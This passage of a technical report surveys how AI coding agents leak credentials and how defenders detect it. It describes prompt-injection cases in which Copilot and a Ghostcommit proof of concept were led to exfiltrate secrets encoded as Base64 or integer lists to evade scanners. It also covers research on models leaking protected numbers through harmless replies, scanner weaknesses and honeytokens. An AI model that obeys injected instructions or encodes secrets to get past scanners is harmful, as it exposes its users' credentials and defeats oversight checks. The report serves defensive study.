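- The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub, because the agent's job was to publish code there.

The agent committed a 158 KB file of Base64 text that encoded a long list of running processes with four credentials in it. A standard command-line tool did the encoding, so the model could not introduce errors into it. A reviewer could hardly have missed a file that large, but would have had to decode it to learn what had leaked.

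The three attacks are not a controlled comparison. GitHub had added protections that the other two agents lacked, including the secret scanner, so we do not know whether a scanner would have caught their leaks. Guan also doesn't report testing Copilot's scanner with the same tokens unencoded, though it would probably have caught them because it searched for their prefixes. The Copilot case is good evidence that one standard encoding defeated a scanner in a real product, but it cannot show how often this happens elsewhere.

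All three companies confirmed the findings, but their fixes mostly dealt with how the attack began. According to SecurityWeek, Google added warnings to the system prompt, and Anthropic blocked one command. Guan told the outlet that the attack on Anthropic's agent should still work in principle with different instructions, though he had not tried a full bypass.

GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid him $500. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* adds that GitHub had published plans in March for a firewall on outgoing traffic from Actions and for more narrowly scoped secrets. Before passing an issue to Copilot, GitHub now removes text hidden in HTML comments, where Guan had put his instructions. It also withholds comments by people without write access to the repository. These measures make it harder to inject instructions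 this way, but they do not affect whether a scanner can recognise a Base64-encoded token once the agent has written one.

### Ghostcommit

In July 2026, the academic ASSET Research Group demonstrated an attack that used a less standard encoding. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), the attacker first put instructions inside an image and referred to it in AGENTS.md, an instruction file for coding agents. An agent working on a later task opened the image and followed the instructions.

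The instructions told the agent to copy the project's .env file, where developers commonly keep keys and passwords, into a new source file as a list of integers. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* explains that secret scanners raised no alert because they do not convert such a list back into text. KEY-1234, for example, would become the list of character codes in the table above. Once the developer published the code, the attacker could read the numbers and convert them back.

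Base64 text often looks out of place in source code, while a list of small numbers could be a lookup table or test data. A reviewer skimming the change would have little reason to stop at the numbers. ThreatCluster's *AI Code Reviewers Exploited by Image-Based Prompt Injection Attacks* cites a survey on the ASSET group's website in which 73% of 6,480 proposed changes were merged without substantive review. Both the change that brings in the hostile image and the later one that carries the secrets out could be merged this way.

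Ghostcommit shows that a list of known encodings will always be incomplete, because an attacker can describe a new one in a sentence and the agent will write it. It was a proof of concept, so it is not evidence that anyone has stolen credentials this way.

### Secrets that influence harmless replies

In every case so far, the agent's output contained the credential or some version of it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) asked whether a secret can leak when the model refuses to reveal it and then answers an unrelated request.

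Researchers put a random one-, two-, four- or eight-digit number in the system prompt of eight commercial models, with an instruction never to reveal it, hint at it or encode it. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. All eight refused every one of 160 direct requests for the secret. The researchers then gave the models harmless tasks, such as listing 20 random numbers, writing a recipe or making up a quiz.

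To read the replies, the researchers trained a decoder, a small language model that guesses the secret from the text. An attacker can produce the training data by giving the same public model secrets of their own choice and recording its replies. For most tests, the researchers drew 1,000 secrets of each length, collected ten replies per task for each secret, and kept a tenth of the secrets for testing. As a check, they trained the same decoders on shuffled answers, and these did no better than chance.

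With two-digit secrets, the best decoders recovered every test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where guessing would succeed 1% of the time. With four digits, they recovered 82% from Opus and 44% from Gemini, compared with 0.01% by guessing. The 82% came from an adaptive attack that guessed the first digit, asked for more numbers beginning with that digit, and repeated the process for the remaining digits. With eight digits, the best decoder got 41% of individual digits right, on Gemini, compared with 10% by guessing.

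These are best cases, because the researchers chose the most revealing task and decoder for each model and length. In the two-digit test, the decoder had also seen every possible test secret during training. A separate test, in which the context also contained other numbers of the same length, gives a more cautious estimate. The decoder identified 0.3% to 2.3% of four-digit secrets from Opus and Gemini, which is at least 30 times the rate of guessing but far below 82%.

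Fairoze and colleagues report that Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano never leaked above chance when the secret had four or more digits. The Grok result is hard to reconcile with their finding that seven of the eight models, all but GPT-5.4 nano, revealed the first digit of an eight-digit secret more than 30% of the time. A leak confined to the first digit may have almost disappeared when averaged over all eight digits.

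### Why avoiding a number can reveal it

The researchers' explanation is "suppression". A model told to protect the number 47 tends to avoid writing 47, and the gap is itself a clue. They measure suppression as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

where P(secret) is the share of the model's numbers that equal the secret, and P(uniform) is the share expected if every number were equally likely. For a two-digit secret, P(uniform) is 1%. If the secret makes up only 0.4% of the numbers the model writes, suppression is 0.6.

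A missing number alone would not identify the secret, because ten lists of 20 random numbers would omit about 13 of the 100 possible values by chance. The decoder needs more replies or has to detect subtler patterns.

The best evidence for suppression comes from the test with several numbers in the context, where the decoder recovered the protected number from most of the models but performed at chance on the unprotected ones. The wording of the instruction also mattered for Opus. The decoder read 64% of the digits of a two-digit secret from Opus under a long, formal confidentiality policy, but 5%, which is below chance, under a one-line request to keep the secret private. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about 70% under every wording. That test used only ten secrets for each model, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference for Opus is large. A stern instruction may make this kind of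 leak worse, even though it may help against direct requests.

Suppression also rises with leakage across the eight models, with a rank correlation of 0.95. That correlation mostly reflects the gap between models that leak and models that hardly do; the researchers found no clear relationship among the three leakiest models. They write in the abstract that more capable models leak more, but in the appendix they call this link suggestive, because removing either of two models makes it statistically insignificant.

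### From digits to credentials

Requests for lists of random numbers of the same length as the secret leaked the most, but few users would send such requests. Open-ended writing tasks revealed almost nothing in the main experiment. To test more natural requests, the researchers hid a single digit in the system prompt and used 178 prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot. They deleted every digit from the replies before giving them to the decoder, which still identified the secret digit 61% of the time for Opus, against 10% by chance. The wording of the replies must therefore have varied with the secret.

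The researchers found a similar effect with personal facts. They trained a classifier to tell whether Opus had a given fact about a user in its context when it wrote a routine text such as an email. At a false-positive rate of 2.4%, the classifier detected 14% of the facts, compared with 8% for a language model that looked for the facts in the text. The test covered only one user profile.

An API key would be much harder to recover than a four-digit number, because a random 16-character key contains 95 bits and a four-digit number only about 13. Fairoze and colleagues tested only digits and yes-or-no facts, and recovery was already poor at eight digits. Nobody could notice a model suppressing a whole key, either, because the model would practically never write that key by chance. The first few characters might still leak, as the first digits did, but there would normally be far too many remaining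 characters to guess.

The attack also requires the attacker to know or guess which model the agent runs on, know the length of the secret and be able to send the agent repeated messages. Training the adaptive decoder for four-digit secrets took 200,000 queries, which cost about $5,000 for Opus and $11,400 for Gemini 3.1 Pro at August 2026 prices. The attacker pays this once and can reuse the decoder against other users of the same model. The method is therefore a more realistic threat to short PINs than to API keys.

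For a longer secret, the researchers used prompt injection instead. They planted a nine-digit US Social Security number in a personal assistant's files and got the agent to encode each digit as a feature of its reply that anyone could count. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini, although neither model disclosed it in about 350 direct requests. This was an ordinary encoded leak, using a code the attacker had chosen. Gemini never wrote the number in plain text while working out the encoding, but Opus did in 69 of its 70 trials, so a scanner that read everything Opus generated could have found it.

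When a secret only influences harmless replies, a scanner has no string to find. Fairoze and colleagues argue that a defence would have to make the model's output nearly independent of the secret. For a short PIN, developers might train the model to write the protected number as often as any other. The researchers know of no equivalent method for secrets that could be any text, and they did not test whether randomly altering replies would help. Developers can avoid the problem for many credentials by keeping them out of the context window.

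## Output scanners

An output scanner checks an agent's output for credentials. Some scanners compare the text with a list of the owner's real credentials. Others work without such a list and look for strings that resemble credentials, based on the string itself or the words around it. All of them start from the exact string, but a scanner can also find an encoded credential if it can decode it.

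### Matching known credentials

If the owner can list the credentials an agent might hold, the scanner only has to search each message for those strings and report any match. A random 16-character key practically never occurs by chance, so a match is almost always the real key. Short passwords are harder to detect reliably, because a scanner searching for "summer" would flag a lot of ordinary prose.

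An output scanner that looks for exact matches to a list of known credentials misses any credential that isn't on the list, such as a token that a service issued an hour ago or a password the agent found in a file. It also misses a listed credential if one character has changed. The scanner needs a list of approved destinations for each credential, or it will flag every legitimate login.

A file of live credentials is a target for theft, so the scanner can store a hash of each credential instead. A cryptographic hash function turns any string into a fixed-length value, and recovering a random key from that value is impractical. The scanner can't use the hash of a whole message to find a key inside it, so it has to hash every stretch of text as long as the key. A message of 2,000 characters contains 1,961 stretches of 40 characters, which a computer can hash in a few milliseconds. If the credentials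 have different lengths, the scanner repeats the search for each length.

Hashing protects passwords less well, because a thief who steals the hashes can hash billions of likely passwords and compare the results. A keyed hash, which mixes in a second secret stored elsewhere, prevents this unless the thief obtains that secret too.

### Matching formats

Many providers give their credentials a recognisable format. Amazon's long-term access key IDs, for example, consist of the letters AKIA followed by 16 more characters. A scanner can search for this format with a regular expression, a pattern that specifies which characters may appear in which order, so it doesn't need a list of existing keys. Gitleaks and TruffleHog, two widely used open-source scanners, rely mainly on such patterns.

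Some formats also include a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest of the key. In the token format that GitHub introduced in 2021, the last six characters are a 32-bit checksum, and a scanner can recalculate it without contacting GitHub. A random string with the right prefix and length would pass about once in 4.3 billion tries, and a placeholder that a developer typed will almost certainly fail.

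A rule also has to specify what may come before and after the key, and mistakes there can make a scanner miss keys in the correct format. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) tested a scanner Mishra wrote on keys generated from its own rules and placed in 12 contexts, such as a quoted value, a list and a web address. The scanner recognised at least 99.7% of the keys in ten of the contexts, but the rate fell to 52% when the key ended in a hyphen.

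The affected rules required a word boundary after the key, meaning a point where a letter, digit or underscore meets some other character. There is no word boundary between a hyphen and a quotation mark, so the rules for Google Cloud keys and for SendGrid, an email service, never matched a key that ended in a hyphen. If the last character is equally likely to be any of 64 symbols, this affects one key in 64.

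Gitleaks 8.21.2 had a different defect. For six of the nine credential types it recognised in the test, its rules matched a key only if it was followed by certain characters, such as a quotation mark, space or semicolon, so it missed keys followed by a comma, closing bracket or ampersand. Ampersands separate values in a web address, so Gitleaks could miss a key there unless it came last. This gap is serious because agents can leak credentials through web addresses.

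Such defects are easy to overlook because developers usually test a rule on one or two keys in quotation marks. They are also easy to reintroduce. Mishra's first repair of the hyphen problem fixed all five affected rules but made two of them miss keys they had found before.

TruffleHog did not depend on the neighbouring characters, but it recognised only six of ten credential types when each key was alone in a file. It ignored Amazon key IDs unless the matching secret key appeared nearby, which is reasonable because the ID alone does not give access to an account.

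### Measuring randomness

Keys without a known format still tend to look random. Scanners measure this with Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ p(c) × log2 p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are *c*, and the sum covers each different character once. In the eight-character string "password", s appears twice and six other letters appear once each, so the entropy is 2/8 × log2 4 + 6 × 1/8 × log2 8, or 2.75 bits.

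A scanner flags strings that exceed both a minimum length and an entropy threshold. A string of *n* characters cannot score more than log2 *n*, which it reaches when all its characters are different. A 16-character key can therefore never score above 4, however random it is. The fake credential from the previous section scores as follows:

| String | Entropy (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| password | 2.75 |
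| KEY-1234 | 3.00 |
| KEY-1234 in Base64 (S0VZLTEyMzQ=) | 3.58 |
| KEY-1234 in hex (4b45592d31323334) | 2.73 |

Converting the key to hex preserves its information but lowers its score to just below that of "password". Hex has only 16 symbols, so the entropy of a hex string cannot exceed 4 bits per character (log2 16), whatever its length. The limit for Base64 is 6 bits, and a random 40-character Base64 string averages about 4.8. A threshold of 4.5 would therefore flag most such Base64 strings but no hex strings. Lan and colleagues tested an entropy filter that blocked long values above 4 bits, and it could not have blocked a hex-encoded key either.

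Most hex-encoded keys have an entropy well below the limit of 4 bits per character. The hex code for every letter or digit begins with one of only five symbols, 3 to 7, which makes the output less varied. A random key of 40 letters and digits has an entropy of about 3.4 bits per character after conversion.

Scanners can set a lower threshold for hex, but software projects contain a lot of harmless hex, such as the 40-digit hashes that Git usually uses to identify commits. *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that TruffleHog had mistaken many of these hashes for secrets.

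Entropy also measures how varied a string's characters are, not whether the string is secret. In nearly 300,000 lines of real code, the entropy rule in Mishra's scanner raised one alarm, for a constant that lists the characters allowed in web addresses. A list that contains each character once has the highest possible entropy for its length. Memorable passwords that people choose usually score too low to trigger an alarm.

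### Checking whether a key works

A scanner can also check whether a suspected key works by trying it on the service that would have issued it. This rules out placeholders and revoked keys, which cause many false alarms. TruffleHog can perform this check for many types of credential.

A failed check is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a real key can also fail. The service may be down, it may accept the key only from certain addresses, or the scanner may have found only half of a two-part credential. The scanner may also be unable to reach a database on a private network. Mishra had to switch verification off because the test environment could not contact the providers.

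The check also takes time, during which the scanner has to either hold the agent's message or let it through. If the string is a honeytoken, a fake credential that defenders have planted, trying it can set off their alarm.

### Reading the context

People can often recognise a placeholder from the text around it. A tutorial's connection string with "username" and "password" in place of real values is plainly an example, even though it matches the pattern for a database login. Several research groups have trained language models to distinguish placeholders from real credentials.

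*IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that warns developers before they post a secret in a public bug report. The extension finds possible secrets with 761 regular expressions, then passes each one, with 200 characters of surrounding text, to a small model called CodeBERT. The researchers trained the model on about 40,600 examples that people had labelled as secret or harmless. The check takes about a fifth of a second, which is fast enough to screen an agent's messages before they are sent.

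The regular expressions alone had a precision of 6.8%, meaning that only 6.8% of the strings they flagged were real secrets. With the model added, precision rose to 92%, and recall, the share of real secrets that the detector flags, was 93%. On 178 other repositories, recall dropped to 87% and precision to 51%, which is probably closer to the precision a new user would see.

Precision depends heavily on the share of candidates that are real secrets. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.985 for a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters. Half of the 3,000 candidates in that test were real secrets. A model that catches 98.5% of real secrets and wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless strings would get that score, but its precision would fall to about 70% if only 3.4% of the candidates were real.

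Wang and colleagues' system, Argus, uses GPT-4o to investigate each string that TruffleHog flags. It checks the string's format, reads the surrounding text, and then looks at how the rest of the project uses the string or the file that holds it. The last step improved accuracy the most, from 77% to 95% on 97 test cases. An email or a chat reply has no project to inspect, so this step would help less with most of an agent's output. Argus took about 42 seconds per case, which is acceptable for an audit but slow for a check on every tool call.

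If a model-based classifier runs on another company's servers, the scanner discloses every suspected credential to that company. The classifier also reads text that an attacker may have influenced, so the attacker could try to mislead it as well as the agent. Because these systems begin with regular expressions, the classifier never receives a secret that the patterns miss.

### Undoing encodings

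To find encoded credentials, a scanner can decode any text that might be Base64, hex or another common encoding, then apply its usual rules to the result. If the result also looks encoded, the scanner can decode it again. It needs a limit on the number of rounds and the amount of text it decodes, or an attacker could exhaust its resources with deeply nested data.

A scanner that knows the credentials can instead calculate their encoded forms in advance and search for those. Hex needs one form for capital letters and another for small ones. Base64 needs three, because it converts three bytes at a time into four symbols. The result depends on whether the key starts at the first, second or third byte of a group:

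| Text before the key | Base64 output | Part that depends only on the key |
|---|---|---|
| None | S0VZLTEyMzQ= | S0VZLTEyMz |
| x | eEtFWS0xMjM0 | tFWS0xMjM0 |
| xx | eHhLRVktMTIzNA== | LRVktMTIzN |

With three characters in front, the key starts at the beginning of a group again, so it takes the first form. The symbols at the edges can mix bits from the key with bits from its neighbours, so the scanner ignores them and searches for the ten-symbol strings in the last column. It can then find KEY-1234 anywhere in a longer Base64 text without decoding it. The scanner should first remove line breaks, which Base64 tools often insert, and allow for the URL-safe variant, which replaces two of the 64 symbols.

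The scanner can store hashes of a credential's encoded forms instead of the forms themselves. The number of forms grows quickly if the agent may apply several encodings in turn. With ten encodings and up to three layers, each credential has 10 + 100 + 1,000, or 1,110, encoded forms, not counting the different alignments of Base64.

Either approach could have caught the Base64 leak that got past GitHub's scanner, if the scanner could process a large file and, for the second approach, had been given the credentials. Defenders can extend either approach to reversed text, ROT13 and lists of character codes. They can also replace look-alike characters with the ordinary ones before searching. All these encodings follow fixed rules that defenders can write into the scanner.

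A private cipher follows a rule too, but only the attacker and the agent know it. A simple one replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, and there are about 4 × 10^26 ways to do that. Trying more rules doesn't help, because for any text and any key of the same length, some rule turns the text into the key. For example, "birthday" becomes KEY-1234 if each character's code is shifted by its own suitable amount. A scanner that accepted every possible decoding would therefore flag every message.

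Semantic encodings are also open-ended. A scanner can check the first letters of words for an acrostic, but an attacker could use the last letters, the number of words in each sentence or a private list of synonyms. The scanner would need the exact rule to decode the credential, and could then recognize it only if it matched a known key or format.

The accuracy tests described below provide little evidence of how well scanners detect encoded leaks. Mishra did not test encoded leaks, Wang and colleagues define a secret as plain text, and Rahman and colleagues warn that their patterns may miss heavily disguised secrets.

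### Measured accuracy

Even for verbatim credentials, the results vary so much that no scanner has a single accuracy figure. The last row of this table comes from Apiiro's study of Claude Code settings files:

| Test | What the scanners searched | Gitleaks | TruffleHog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | GitHub bug reports | 49% precision, 90% recall | 55% precision, 94% recall |
| Wang and colleagues | 97 findings from public repositories | 79% precision, 46% recall | Used to select the cases |
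| Mishra | Generated keys of ten types | 100% precision, 80–90% recall | 100% precision, 60% recall |
| Apiiro | 1,122 settings files with secrets | Flagged 50% of files | Flagged 57% of files |

Gitleaks found 90% of the secrets in one test and 46% in another, mainly because the tests contained different kinds of secret. Wang and colleagues included GitHub tokens, and Gitleaks found 10% of them. The perfect precision in Mishra's test depended on which harmless examples it included. Both scanners raised false alarms on real code.

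That test also cannot rank the scanners. Each scanner found either every key of a given type or none, so the 400 keys provide only ten independent observations. Mishra calculated that none of the differences between the scanners was statistically significant.

Placeholders and other harmless strings cause most false alarms in large repositories. Wang and colleagues ran TruffleHog on copies of public projects from 2022 and had security specialists examine 2,000 randomly chosen findings. Fewer than 3.4% were real leaks. Most of the others were default values, placeholders, debugging information or repeated strings. Projects with more than 50 findings produced about three-quarters of the total, so the sample gives extra weight to these unusual projects.

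Scanners also raise false alarms on popular, well-maintained projects. In ten of them, including Kubernetes and the main Bitcoin software, Wang and colleagues counted 370 false alarms from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks. Mishra's scanner raised only ten alarms on four Python projects, but all were false, and six came from the same example database address in the documentation.

None of these tests used the output of a working agent. Bug reports are probably the closest match, since they mix prose with logs and code. An agent that writes documentation or configuration files would produce many placeholders, while one that handles billing questions might produce hardly any.

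### The Claude Code settings files

Apiiro's study shows how scanners handle credentials that have no distinctive format. Claude Code can save an approved terminal command, including any password in it, to a settings file. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub. At least 1,122 of them, or about 1%, held real secrets, 1,379 different ones in all. Including older versions of the file, shared team settings and saved chat transcripts raises the total to 2,539.

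Gitleaks flagged 564 of the 1,122 files and TruffleHog flagged 643. Together they caught 81% and missed 215 files. Only 300 files triggered both scanners, which suggests that running both is worthwhile. These figures may overstate the detection rate, because a scanner could flag a file for one secret and miss another in it, and the count excludes any secrets that Apiiro missed.

According to Cybernews, Apiiro attributes the misses to the kind of secret involved. Scanners look for a provider's prefix or a long random string, so they can miss a password in a terminal command, which may be an ordinary word. The 1,379 secrets included 379 database passwords and 43 server logins, compared with 42 GitHub, GitLab and npm tokens and 23 Amazon keys.

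The file format may have contributed. The settings file uses JSON, which puts a backslash before a quotation mark inside a command. A backslash therefore follows any token at the end of a quoted argument, and Gitleaks 8.21.2 did not accept a backslash after many types of key. However, Mishra did not test a backslash, and Apiiro may have used a version with different rules.

Looser rules for passwords would catch more of these secrets but also raise more false alarms. GitLab, a company that hosts code, explains in *Pipeline secret detection* that its scanner searches for passwords only in specific contexts, such as web addresses, to keep its results reliable. For the settings files, GitLab recommends a simpler measure in *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, which is to reject any upload that adds a file with that name. This works whatever the password looks like,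 but it checks only newly added files, so a team first has to remove the copies it already tracks.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, recommended the secret scanning that GitHub and other hosts provide, and said his team was considering building some into the product. Judging by Apiiro's figures, ordinary pattern scanning would probably miss a substantial number of exposed credentials. A tool that saves commands could avoid much of the problem by replacing literal passwords with references to environment variables.

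### Where the scanner stands

A scanner can only find a credential in text that reaches it, so its position matters as much as its rules:

| Position | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply | Credentials shown to the user | Everything the agent sends through tools |
| Tool arguments | Credentials that the model writes into a call | Values that the shell or a script adds later |
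| Commits | Credentials in files bound for the repository | Leaks by any other route |
| Network egress, where traffic leaves the machine | Credentials sent by the agent or by its scripts | Encrypted content that the scanner cannot open, and leaks that need no new connection |

Many chat services display a reply while the model is still writing it. A scanner that waits for a complete match would recognise a key only after the user had seen nearly all of it. To prevent this, the software can hold back the newest text, a stretch as long as the longest credential, until the scanner has checked it.

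A scanner on tool arguments can catch a secret sent in one piece, as in some of the leaks in *Silent Egress*. But a command can refer to an environment variable by name, and the shell inserts the value only after the scanner has approved the command. A command that commits a file to a repository contains the file's name but not its contents, so the scanner needs to read the file as well. According to Cybernews, Apiiro found secrets in the settings files of 1,105 repositories, and Claude helped write the relevant commit in 539 of them.

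A commit scanner should run before the upload, because others may copy a public file before its owner can remove it. The scanner also doesn't protect files that leave by another route, such as in a published package. The security company Lakera examined about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, and found 428 that contained Claude Code's settings file. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 33 of these files held live credentials. Claude Code sets Git on the developer's computer to ignore the file, but npm doesn't use that setting when it builds a package.

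A scanner at the network boundary can inspect what scripts send, including the credentials stolen by the weather skill that Chen and colleagues found, but most web traffic is encrypted, so the operator has to route it through a proxy that decrypts it. Without the proxy, the scanner can usually identify the server the agent contacts but can't read what the agent sends.

The network scanner can also miss a leak that reaches the outsider through the service where the agent already works. Elad Meged of Novee Security found several such weaknesses in Claude Code's GitHub workflow, and Anthropic fixed each one he reported. In the last round, he told Help Net Security in *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he recovered secrets with no outbound connection to an attacker and no writes or logs. He said the software around the model approved a command because it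 looked safe, then published the output by default. To catch the leak, a scanner would have had to check that output before it was published.

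## Planted credentials and leakage counted over a session

Defenders can plant a fake credential that no task needs, known as a honeytoken or canary token. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send it anywhere or log in with it, so any sign of it outside the place where the defenders put it is worth investigating. A real credential found by a scanner in an agent's output is harder to judge, because the agent may have been entitled to send it there.

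### Two kinds of alarm

Defenders can watch for the honeytoken's text or for its use. To detect the text, they scan the model's output for the planted string. FINOS, an organisation for open-source software in finance, recommends in *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection* that developers build this check into the plug-ins that connect a language model to other systems. False alarms are rare because the defenders know the exact string, and a scanner that checks each message before releasing it can stop the leak. But like any other output scanner, it misses an encoded string unless it can decode it.

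The alarm for a planted key comes from the service where a thief tries to use it. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (2026), the security blogger hrbrmstr describes a small network of decoy servers that offer configuration files containing fake cloud credentials. When a thief tries one at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a monitoring service sends an alert. The decoy server's logs show which address took the file and what else the visitor did.

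| | Text match | Alarm on use |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The planted string appears in text that the scanner reads | Someone tries the planted key |
| Encoded or split leaks | The scanner misses them unless it can undo the change | The alarm sounds once the thief has rebuilt the key and tries it |
| Timing | Before the message leaves, if the scanner holds it back | After the theft, sometimes by months |
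| Silent when | The leak takes a route that nobody scans | The thief never tries the key |

An alarm on use works whatever form the key left in, because the thief needs the exact string to log in. By the time the alarm goes off, though, any real credentials stored beside the fake have probably leaked too, and the defenders have to revoke them. The alarm also doesn't prove theft, since an agent might innocently try every key it finds while fixing a fault.

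In 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately published a working AWS key on GitHub and monitored the account behind it, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. AWS recognised the string and notified Permiso the same day, but Permiso's own monitoring showed attackers trying to use the account within minutes. The heaviest use came about 40 days later, when the account processed more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Revoking the key at the first alert would have prevented this, but Permiso left it active to see what the attackers would do.

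### The Dragos experiment

From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos ran a much larger test of alarms that go off when a planted secret is used. A team led by HD Moore, its chief research officer, sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing planted secrets, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that each prompt contained a one-time web address, a fake login and a real AWS key to an empty account. Because each secret appeared in only one prompt, any use of it proved that someone had read that prompt, as Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* points out.

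Dragos found signs of a breach at at least three hosting providers, companies that run models on their servers. In the worst case, thieves took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tried some of the keys within hours and made tens of thousands of requests with them. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that the thieves looked for stored files and more secrets, and tried to activate AI models at the account holder's expense. None of the three providers knew about the breach until Dragos told them.

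The planted secrets also helped Moore work out where the copying took place. A provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so he concluded that the thieves were copying data where requests entered the provider's systems. To investigate resellers, he sent identical requests to the same model by different routes and watched which secrets somebody later used. He concluded that some resellers had logged prompts and passed them to people who tried the credentials. Defenders can use the same method by planting a different honeytoken in each file or system prompt, so that an alarm identifies the source of the leak.

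Between July and October, computers belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted web addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", even though these settings are supposed to stop providers from keeping the data.

These results don't measure how often agents leak credentials, because Dragos was not testing agents that had read hostile text. Companies that handled the prompts exposed the secrets, so a scanner on a model's replies would have found nothing. Any key that an agent reads into its context window can be exposed the same way if another company runs the model. The counts are also minimums, because a thief who copied a prompt but never tried its secrets left no trace. Cybernews reports that a few alarms came late, when someone opened addresses months after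 Dragos had sent the only request containing them.

OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many providers, removed three of them and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 of its connections. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the three as Together AI, Phala and Novita, although Network Security Magazine says OpenRouter had not identified them. All three companies published explanations. Phala said an attacker had broken into a server, and Novita said a routing error had sent some requests to the model's developer.

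Together AI said that a coding agent had exposed a repository credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored samples of customers' prompts from June and July. If that account is right, one agent's leak put any credentials in those prompts at risk.

Other researchers have used planted keys to test routing services. Xcitium's *Malicious LLM Routers* summarises an audit of 28 paid and 400 free routers, in which 17 routers accessed the researchers' AWS keys.

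### Generating realistic fakes

The AWS keys in the Dragos prompts looked genuine because AWS had issued them. Defenders who make up their own keys have to imitate the real format, or an attacker may recognise the fakes by their prefix, length or checksum. Chauhan and Revankar built a generator called DP-HONEY for this purpose.

DP-HONEY takes a sample of real credentials in one format and counts how often each pair of adjacent characters, or bigram, appears. It adds random noise from a Laplace distribution to these counts, usually changing them a little and occasionally a lot. It then writes a new string one character at a time, choosing each character according to the noisy counts.

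Suppose that in the sample "K" follows "A" 30 times, "7" follows "A" 10 times, and nothing else follows "A". Without noise, the generator would write "K" after "A" 75% of the time. If the noise changes the counts to 32 and 7, the generator would write "K" 82% of the time.

The noise protects the real credentials in the sample, which the fakes might otherwise partly reveal. It gives the count table a property called ε-differential privacy. For any two samples D and D′ that differ by one credential, and any set S of possible tables,

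P(table from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(table from D′ is in S)

With ε = 0.1, including a particular credential can make a given result at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 5, it can make the result up to 148 times as likely, which is little protection. The same limit applies to any fakes generated from the table, however many an attacker collects. Chauhan and Revankar do not report their value of ε, so the strength of their guarantee is unknown.

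The guarantee does not mean that an attacker will mistake the fakes for real keys. Reducing ε improves privacy but requires more noise, which makes the fakes less realistic. Chauhan and Revankar make this distinction and list several tests of realism, including entropy, valid formatting and a small neural network trained to tell fakes from real keys. However, their tabulated results for DP-HONEY show how reliably it detects leaks, not how well the fakes passed those tests.

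DP-HONEY's counts of neighbouring characters cannot reproduce a checksum, so an attacker could reject almost every fake GitHub token unless the defenders added a valid checksum separately. The generated strings also don't belong to any account, so a provider such as AWS has no reason to raise an alarm when someone tries them. Defenders can monitor attempts to use a fake password on a server they run themselves, but otherwise DP-HONEY depends on the text match. A key that a provider has issued avoids both problems.

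### Setting the threshold

An exact text match needs no threshold, but a detector that tolerates small changes to the string produces a score and therefore needs one. DP-HONEY sets the threshold with split conformal calibration, using harmless outputs that the defenders have set aside. With 499 such outputs and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 495th score in ascending order. If a new harmless output comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 500 places in the combined ranking. Only the top five places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/500, or 1%.

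This reasoning assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new output could swap places with any of the old ones without changing the probabilities. That assumption fails if the agent starts a different kind of work or an attacker changes what the agent writes. Calibration also controls only false alarms, not the share of leaks that the detector misses.

In a test on a small set of scenarios, the detector had perfect precision and recall with and without calibration, so the test could not show an improvement in detection. Calibration raised coverage, presumably the share of harmless outputs that fall below the threshold, from 98.4% to 99.8%, against a target of 99%. Its main benefit was that nobody had to adjust the threshold by hand.

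### The chance that a thief takes a fake

Suppose that an agent's context contains *m* real credentials and *k* honeytokens, and an attacker who can't tell them apart takes one at random. Let β be the share of leaked honeytokens that the detector misses. The probability of detection is then

P(detect) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

With three real keys, six planted ones and β = 0.01, the probability of detecting the theft is 6/9 × 0.99, or 0.66. The attacker took only one string, so the detector has one chance to detect the theft, and only if that string is a fake. Chauhan and Revankar warn against counting the six planted keys as six chances, which would give 1 − β^6, or almost certain detection.

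Adding more honeytokens brings diminishing returns:

| Honeytokens beside three real keys | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.90 |

In the example with six honeytokens, the attacker takes a real key without raising an alarm one time in three. A better detector cannot reduce that figure, because β matters only when the attacker takes a fake, and a missed fake gives the attacker nothing of value. If the defenders keep all real credentials out of the context window, *m* is zero and every theft involves a fake.

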